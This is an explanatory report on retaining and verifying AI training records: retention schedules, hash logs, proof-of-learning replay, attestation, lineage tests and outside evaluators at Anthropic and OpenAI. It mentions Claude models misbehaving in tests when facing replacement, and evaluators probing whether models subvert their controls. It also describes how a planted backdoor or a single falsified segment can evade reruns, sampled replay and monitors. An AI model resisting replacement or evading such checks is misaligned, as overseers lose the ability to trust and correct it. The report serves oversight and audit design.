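A litigation hold suspends a company's normal deletions. In the United States, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if its retention schedule allows deletion. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them. Its duty under the order to keep new logs ended that September.

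Authors suing OpenAI wanted to know why it had deleted two datasets of pirated books in 2022. OpenAI first told the court that it had stopped using them, then argued that its reasons were protected as privileged legal advice. In November 2025 the judge ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. A signed disposition record from 2022 stating the reason for the deletion might have prevented much of this dispute.

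Under US federal rules, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to a company only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of it. Following an ordinary deletion schedule is therefore a reasonable defence, but only until the duty to preserve begins.

The same case can treat data and weights differently. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 required it to destroy its pirated book files, subject to any duty to preserve evidence, but not to destroy a model. If a deletion order and a legal hold cover the same checkpoint, the developer should ask the court which prevails. Meanwhile, it could take the model out of service and restrict access to an encrypted copy, to preserve the evidence while preventing anyone from using the weights.

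Developers may also want to keep weights for their own reasons. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models and models in significant internal use for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value of old models to users and researchers, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It had also seen Claude models misbehave in tests when they faced replacement.

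The promise is generous by the standards of records schedules, and it should cover most models that harm a customer. It may not cover a checkpoint like the early copy of Claude Opus 4.6 involved in one of the cybersecurity incidents, depending on what counts as significant use. Keeping weights also doesn't preserve the logs needed to explain them or the software needed to run them.

### What archivists would add

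Archival researchers call much of the missing explanation "paradata". The word originally referred to by-products of computerised surveys, such as keystrokes and cursor movements, which the sociologist Mick Couper realised could show how people had answered the questions. InterPARES uses it more broadly to mean information about the procedures and tools that people used to create or process something, and about those people. For a training run, this would include an engineer's reason for changing the reward code as well as the change itself.

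Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh (2023), in *Positioning paradata*, developed the idea for archivists who use AI tools on their own collections, so applying it to frontier model development is an extension. They also report that Mark Mudge, who works on digital images of cultural heritage, called the boundary between paradata and metadata a "distinction without a difference" and preferred to speak of provenance. He has a point about AI training, since ISO 23081 and PROV can already hold most of this information. The term "paradata" is useful mainly as a reminder to record people's reasons.

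*Navigating accountability* (Cameron, Franks and colleagues, 2025), the main study of paradata in AI laws, examined laws, regulations and frameworks from the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Singapore. These texts clearly describe activities that imply a need for records, but it can be hard to tell which documents would be sufficient evidence. Under the AI Act, for example, developers of general-purpose models must describe their key design choices and the reasons for them. A developer could draw on the minutes of the original meeting or write a paragraph a year later, but the minutes would be much better evidence.

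Feliciati and Duranti (2025), in *The responsible use of Artificial Intelligence in archives*, argue that paradata should cover the whole period in which an organisation uses an AI tool. A single form completed on release day would not do this. Huvila (2025) warns that documenting a system's technical characteristics is not enough, because the human side of its use also matters. Both write about the use of AI in archives and the humanities, but a developer's approvals and waivers are the same kind of evidence.

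### A draft schedule for an AI developer

The schedule below is an illustration, and its retention periods are judgements rather than legal advice. A litigation hold would suspend any scheduled deletion, and a court or regulator could require deletion sooner.

| Class | Keep for | Clock starts when | Action at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that the developer released, used internally or tested for release | 10 years | The last service using them closes | Consider permanent preservation |
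| Other intermediate checkpoints | 2 years | The developer releases the finished model | Delete the weights, keep the manifests |
| Run logs, approvals and waivers | 10 years | The last known descendant retires | Review, then destroy or keep |
| Logs of failed runs | 10 years | The run stops | Review, then destroy or keep |
| Weights from failed runs | 90 days | The run stops | Delete, unless another run used them or the model behaved dangerously |
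| Training data | 2 years | The last model trained on it retires | Delete the contents, keep the manifest and filtering record |

The ten-year period for released weights is as long as the EU's period for documentation, but it starts when the model leaves service. Keeping the weights lets an investigator test the model that the documents describe. A continually retrained model could have a separate rule, such as keeping every deployed version for two years and then only one version from each week.

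The two-year retention period for other checkpoints allows time to find problems that take a long time to notice, such as the classifier gap that Anthropic overlooked for eleven months. A developer that deleted these checkpoints on release day could not later measure when a fault began to change the model's behaviour.

Run logs need a trigger that follows the lineage graph. If $D(x)$ is the set of descendants of model $x$ and $r(y)$ is the year in which model $y$ retires, the earliest year for destroying the log of $x$ is

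$$T(x) = 10 + \max_{y \in \{x\} \cup D(x)} r(y)$$

If a company retires its base model in 2027 but keeps a small model descended from it in service until 2031, it should keep the base model's log until 2041, ten years after the smaller model retires. A developer that publishes open weights can't know when the last descendant retires, so it should keep those logs permanently. The logs take up little space if the weights aren't stored with them.

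Records of failed runs matter because a developer may release the best of many attempts. Suppose 20 runs produce equally safe models, but chance moves each measured safety score up or down with a standard deviation of two points. If the developer releases the model with the highest score, that score will be about 3.7 points above the true level on average. Someone who sees only that score will overestimate the model's safety, but could correct the error with the logs of the other 19 runs. The weights from those runs are less useful and can usually be deleted after 90 days. However, if a developer stopped a run because the model behaved dangerously, its weights may be the best evidence of what went wrong.

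Training data is kept for the shortest time after its models retire because it is the record class most likely to contain personal or copyrighted material. The manifest should list a hash for each item that passed filtering. If someone later asks whether an image was in the dataset, the developer can hash the image and look for a match. This works only for an exact copy, not a resized one. The list may need protection, because anyone who has it could check whether a known private file was in the training data.

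## Whether an outsider can check that the record is true

A developer could follow that retention schedule for decades and still preserve a false record. Suppose nobody updates the label in a launch script, so it logs "dataset version 12" for a run that used version 13. The software signs the entry, adds it to the hash chain and sends the latest hash to an outsider. Ten years later, anyone can confirm that nobody has altered the entry, but it still gives the wrong dataset version. In ISO's terms, the record has integrity but isn't reliable.

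US courts treat whether a file is genuine and whether its contents are true as separate questions. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can show that a copy of a file is genuine by certifying that its hash matches the original's. To use its own file as proof of the events described in it, a company usually also has to show that someone with knowledge supplied the information at or near the time, and that keeping such records was its regular practice. Its opponent can still argue that the source or the method was untrustworthy.

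### Routine, separated duties and an outside custodian

Records managers try to make false entries hard to create. When software makes the same entry every day, before anyone knows which entries will matter, people have little chance to influence its content. In an AI lab, the launch program could hash the data it actually loads and start the run only after logging the result. That would have exposed the wrong dataset label on the first day, but it wouldn't stop someone who can change the launch program from logging a false hash.

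Accounts departments separate duties so that the person who approves a payment can't also record it, which means fraud requires two people. In a lab, training engineers would be unable to edit the log, another team would fetch checkpoints by hash and test them, and the manager who approves a release would belong to neither group. AI agents need the same separation, so no agent should have access to both the training code and the test results.

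Archivists also prefer a custodian who has no stake in what the records show. A lab could deposit its hashes, and ideally sealed copies of its logs, with an auditor or a public archive that its staff can't instruct. As with hash chains, frequent deposits give more protection than a single transfer when the model is released.

Missing entries need a different check, in which auditors compare records that different parties made for different reasons. Suppose a lab's run logs for one quarter add up to 13.1 million chip-hours, but the data centre billed it for 14.4 million. The other 1.3 million may be idle time or unlogged runs. An unlogged run leaves no gap in the log, so an outside bill may be the only sign of it.

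### Why repeating the run usually gives different weights

The obvious way to test a training record is to follow it and see whether the same weights come out. They usually don't, because of the rounding differences mentioned earlier. Imagine a machine that keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,004 to 1,000 and 1,008 to 1,010, so the order of addition matters:

$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \;\to\; 1000, \qquad 1000 + (4 + 4) \;\to\; 1010$$

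Real formats keep more digits but have the same flaw. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, while adding 2 once gives 16,777,218.

A large run adds up gradients from thousands of chips, in an order that can depend on which chip finishes first. Cesarano and Monperrus list other causes of differences between runs, including software that chooses between several versions of the same operation and driver updates that change how a chip does its arithmetic. If a gap of one part in ten million grew by 0.01 per cent a step, it would be about 22,000 times larger after 100,000 steps, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the value. Real runs diverge less smoothly, but even one changed bit changes the hash.

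A hash mismatch is useless as evidence of tampering when rerunning the same training doesn't reproduce the same hash. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine an attacker who takes over a training cluster and plants a backdoor in the model. A clean rerun would produce a different hash, but it would have done so without the attack too.

### The price of a fixed order

Engineers can prevent most of this variation between runs by fixing the order of operations, even in large models. Google reported in 2022 that it could repeat the training of PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, bit for bit from any checkpoint. That result applied to Google's own chips and software, so an outsider would have needed both to repeat the training.

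More recent work has concentrated on how much a fixed order slows training. *DASH* (2026) examines attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. In one widely used program, a fixed order can reduce the speed of the gradient calculation for attention by up to 37.9 per cent. Better scheduling made the fixed-order version up to 1.28 times faster. The whole run slows by less, because this calculation is only one part of it. If the calculation takes up a fifth of training time, the fixed order would lengthen the run by about 12 per cent, and better scheduling could reduce that to about 5 per cent.

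Reinforcement learning has an additional source of variation because the model writes part of its own training data, and its output can change with how servers batch requests. Batch sizes vary, which changes the order of the arithmetic. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab asked a model with 235 billion weights the same question 1,000 times, on a setting that should always pick the most likely next word. Ordinary software gave 80 different answers, while the company's modified version gave one. In a speed test on a model with eight billion weights, the modified version increased the time from 26 to 42 seconds. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models, soon reported an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for their own version, which they used to repeat a reinforcement learning run exactly on a model with eight billion weights.

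Without a fixed order, an outsider can only compare a rerun with the original statistically, as Amirkhanyan and colleagues did with the error curves of Olmo 3 7B. This comparison would expose a badly misdescribed recipe, but it is a poor test for a backdoor, which a careful attacker would design to leave ordinary scores unchanged.

Even with a fixed order, nobody is likely to pay for a frontier run twice to satisfy an auditor. The practical alternatives are to repeat a small part of the run or to rely on other evidence.

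### Signed claims

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes signed statements about training runs and a gate that every model must pass before an organisation trains, fine-tunes or deploys it. The gate takes in the model's files and the signed claims about them, checks the signatures and hashes, rejects file formats that can run hidden code, and scans for malware. It then admits, quarantines or blocks the model and records the decision and the reasons in an audit log.

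A successful check proves only who made the claims and which files the claims are about. *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, a four-page position paper from March 2026, describes plans to measure the gate's delays and coverage but reports no results and no model size. Signing should take little more computation than hashing the files, so it is probably the only technical check that would work on the largest models without further research.

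The OpenSSF model-signing format covers only the signer and the files, and makes no claims about training. Both schemes can use Sigstore, a signing service that also records each signature in a public log. The log gives an outsider evidence that the signature existed by a certain date, so a developer can't write a claim after an incident and backdate it.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that signed statements only shift the recipient's trust from the file to the signer and the machines that produced the claims. They cite LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many providers' models. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised component in its automated release system to publish a version that stole passwords and keys. A compromised release system can put a valid signature on a malicious file because the file did come from the legitimate system, and the same could happen with a training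 cluster.

### Re-running a sample of the training

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning", which lets an inspector repeat parts of a run. With a few later improvements, the procedure goes like this:

1. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints with their optimizer state, logs the data and settings between them, and deposits the hashes with an outsider.
2. After the run, the inspector chooses some of the segments between checkpoints. The developer must not know the choice in advance.
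3. The inspector loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

If $w_{k+1}$ is the logged checkpoint and $w'_{k+1}$ is the inspector's, the segment passes when

$$\lVert w'_{k+1} - w_{k+1} \rVert \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a tolerance for rounding differences. A pass shows that the logged data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next. The inspector must trust that the data files are what their descriptions claim, and that the first checkpoint really held random weights instead of an undisclosed model.

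The first tests used small image classifiers. Later researchers found ways to fabricate checkpoints that pass without the claimed training, in some cases by exploiting the tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud responded in 2023 with extra tests, such as whether a checkpoint has memorized data it was supposedly just trained on, and tried them on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed the tolerance by having the trainer calculate at higher precision and record how it rounded, which produced identical results on different types of graphics chip for a GPT-2 model of similar size. Verde, a 2025 system from the company Gensyn, handles disputes between two trainers by finding the first operation on which they disagree and repeating only that operation.

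A related check has worked on a larger model. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train a model with 32 billion weights on text that outside contributors generated on their own machines. Each contributor also sent a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, so Prime Intellect could check that the text came from the right model. The check verified the generated text but not the weight updates.

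Sampling reduces the computing needed for replay. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 100 of them. An inspector who replays 30 at random has about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one false segment, and uses 3 per cent of the original computing. If only one segment is false, the chance drops to 3 per cent, and one segment may be enough to plant a backdoor. The inspector should therefore also replay segments with restarts, manual interventions or unusually large weight changes. For a model with a trillion weights, the developer would have to keep about 14 petabytes of checkpoints until the inspection was over.

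### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a model was trained on a particular dataset while keeping the dataset secret.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, apply the idea to adapters. The inputs are a public starting model, a declared training program and a hash-like commitment to the dataset. The proof shows that the program, run on that data, turns the starting model into the released one. It can also enforce quotas, such as a maximum share of examples from one source. A recipient needs to trust the mathematics and the software, but not the developer's account of the calculation. The recipient must still trust the description of the data, because the commitment is valid even if the files are mislabelled.

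The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and a recipient can check it in under 200 milliseconds. Creating it takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for each training step with 2,048 tokens, so a fine-tune of 10,000 steps would need two to four days of proving if the steps ran one after another. The method also replaces some of the arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove. This raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 per cent.

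Akgül and colleagues conclude that verifiable fine-tuning is feasible today. The claim deserves some caution, partly because their survey of earlier work strays into keystroke eavesdropping and Wi-Fi sensing. Kaizen, a 2024 system for proving the full training of a network, needed about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier with ten million weights.

Proving a pretraining run is far from practical. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens contains about 7.3 billion sequences of 2,048 tokens, and at 16.8 seconds per sequence, a single prover would need around 3,900 years. Ten thousand provers could share the work, but the 16.8-second figure is for adapters, and proving updates to a trillion weights would take vastly longer.

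### Attestation by the hardware

Some processors can sign a record of the program they load. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When a program starts, the chip hashes the code and settings, signs the hash with its key, and keeps the program's memory encrypted so that the machine's owner can't read or change it. The signature proves that a genuine chip loaded that exact program.

An inspector then has to trust the manufacturer, its handling of the keys and the chip's resistance to tampering. The last is a weakness because researchers with physical access have defeated such protections on several processors, and a lab has physical access to its own machines. Akgül and colleagues point out that protected hardware can't by itself prove which data a run used. The program would have to hash the data as it loaded it and include the hash in the signed statement.

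The computing overhead can be small. On Nvidia's H100 chip, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured an overhead below 7 per cent for most requests to language models, and close to zero for the largest model tested, with 70 billion weights. But they measured models answering questions, and training across thousands of chips involves much more traffic between machines. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, hardware attestation doesn't yet exist at the scale of frontier training. A lab could start with the few machines that write and sign its logs, which would be much easier to protect than the whole cluster.

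### Inferring a parent from the weights

If the log is missing or in doubt, the weights themselves contain evidence of descent. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test whether one model is a fine-tune of another. They subtract the suspected child's weights from the parent's and add the difference to the weights the parent started from, which gives an artificial third model:

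$$w_{\Delta} = w_0 + w_{\text{parent}} - w_{\text{child}}$$

The third model is meant to capture what the child model forgot or changed. For language models, the test gives all three models 300 prompts and collects five answers to each. A small trained network then scores how well the child's and third model's answers together account for the parent model's answers.

In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the test detected 97 per cent of true relationships and wrongly reported one for 2 per cent of unrelated pairs. Results for five other families were similar or slightly better. Those error rates are low enough to settle a dispute about two models, but less suited to searching a large collection. If a hosting site tested 1,000 models against one parent and ten descended from it, the test would find nearly all ten and falsely flag about 20 others.

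The test is also easier to evade after distillation. Shang and colleagues simulated stealing an image classifier, fine-tuning it and distilling the result into a model of a different design. When the copy kept 65 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent for the original, the test caught 76 per cent of cases. They call this "almost perfect detection", which overstates the result, since the test missed about a quarter of cases. When the copy's accuracy was 49 per cent, the test caught only 36 per cent. Removing a large share of a language model's weights also weakened the test, though it damaged the model too.

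To run the test, an inspector needs the weights of both models and has to trust that the parties handed over the real ones. Inside a lab, the test could help confirm that a released model descends from the checkpoint in the log, but it can't show which data or settings the lab used to get from one to the other.

### Evaluators at Anthropic

Because technical checks require so much trust, labs have begun letting outsiders examine their records. A year ago this mostly meant reading documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, then answered follow-up questions in writing and in conversation. The reviewers could judge whether the argument followed from the evidence but had limited means of finding evidence Anthropic hadn't offered.

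Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. According to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*), the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

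Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. Most of the evidence of how a checkpoint was produced is therefore information that evaluators may see but the public may not.

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is moving, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, gave the company broader rights than these, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing,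 staffing and AI use. METR took no payment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measurements and estimates of algorithmic progress, though METR could list the kinds of evidence that were missing.

Access to private records let METR test a public statement. Anthropic's August risk report told the public that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Hashes and signatures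 could not have revealed this, because both versions of the report were authentic.

METR still depended on Anthropic's records and goodwill, and an archivist would want a custodian with fewer ties to the company. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. That kind of check could also help expose unlogged runs. Bot Mutiny notes that METR itself was concerned that criticising redactions could affect its future access. METR also disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

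METR handles versions of its own reviews well. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed.

Outsiders with formal authority have not been able to see the evidence either. The chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic in November about the redactions. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company couldn't provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

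Anthropic is also expanding evaluation with a commercial partner. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe models during training and follow the decisions about them. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's own criteria call for evaluators to be financially independent of the company they examine, which is harder to demonstrate in a joint venture of this size.

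### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They work on site within agreed limits, under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the broadest review relevant to training records. Six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, or on their successors, during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. That review could show whether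 the tests behind a release decision measured what managers thought they did.

It is less clear how much raw material the assessors can see. TMTPost's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, a Chinese news brief, reported that they may consult internal models, source code and training data. Apollo describes its access as scoped, so each team probably sees only what its project needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it doesn't meet chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access, though he welcomes the choice of assessors.

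After a short visit, inspectors also have to take the company's word for anything that happens later. Bot Mutiny summarises an earlier three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI has since reported fixing those that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified the fixes.

### METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss history

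Outsiders can also study records that a lab chooses to publish. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released its history of pretraining loss, which measures how well its base models predict text they haven't seen. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the correct token at position $i$, the loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

and perplexity is $e^{L}$. Lower is better for both. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from these figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to a model's size, data and computing, would suggest a slowdown.

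Outsiders can repeat METR's arithmetic or fit a different curve to the same points, but they can't measure the points again, because the test text is OpenAI's own code and the models are private. The trend would look too steep if OpenAI had left out some weaker recent models, or if some of the test code had ended up in later training data. There is no sign that either happened, but outsiders can't rule it out from the published figures.

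Someone with inside access could easily verify this record. Measuring loss only requires running a saved model over a fixed text, which takes far less compute than training it, and rounding would barely change the result. METR already has staff among OpenAI's assessors. They could pick a few points from the history, check the hashes of the stored models and the test text, and recompute the scores. Searching the training data for the test code would take longer, but it would answer the other doubt, whether the model had trained on that code.

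### A combination that could work today

An outsider can combine several of the easier checks, since no single check covers a frontier run. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest separating training from the steps that give the same output every time, such as preparing data or converting file formats. An inspector can repeat those steps and compare hashes, so only the training requires evidence that is harder to obtain.

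| Claim | Check available now | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The stored weights are the ones the developer approved | Hash the files and compare them with a manifest held outside | That the servers used those files |
| An entry existed before the outcome was known | Compare it with the custodian's dated hash | That the entry was true |
| The developer prepared the data as described | Repeat the preparation and compare hashes | The origin of the raw data |
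| The logged data and settings produced the checkpoint | Repeat random segments on the lab's machines | The segments nobody chose, and the machines |
| The log covers every run | Compare logged chip-hours with outside bills | That the inspector knows of every data centre |
| A manager approved the release on good evidence | Read the documents from the time and interview those involved | People's honesty |

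The sampled replay is the most valuable addition because it tests what happened in the run, not just who signed the record. It would work best if the developer trained in a fixed order from the start. That would slow training by 5 to 12 per cent, which is expensive at this scale, so a developer might accept a tolerance for most of the run and fix the order only in the last stages before release. Repeating 3 per cent of a run that cost $500 million would add about $15 million. The inspectors would have to work on site, since few outsiders own a suitable cluster and no lab would send its weights to an outside cluster.

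Zero-knowledge proofs and protected hardware aren't ready for the main training run. A developer could use the proofs for small fine-tunes on sensitive data, and the hardware for its logging machines. Tests of whether one checkpoint descends from another are best kept for links where the log has failed.

No developer has publicly reported putting a frontier run through all of these checks. Most of the software exists, so the main obstacle is the terms of access. Embedded evaluators would need the right to choose the segments without notice and to publish the result even if it was bad. A result such as "29 of 30 segments matched" reveals nothing about the data mixture or the model's design, so a lab would have little commercial reason to redact it.
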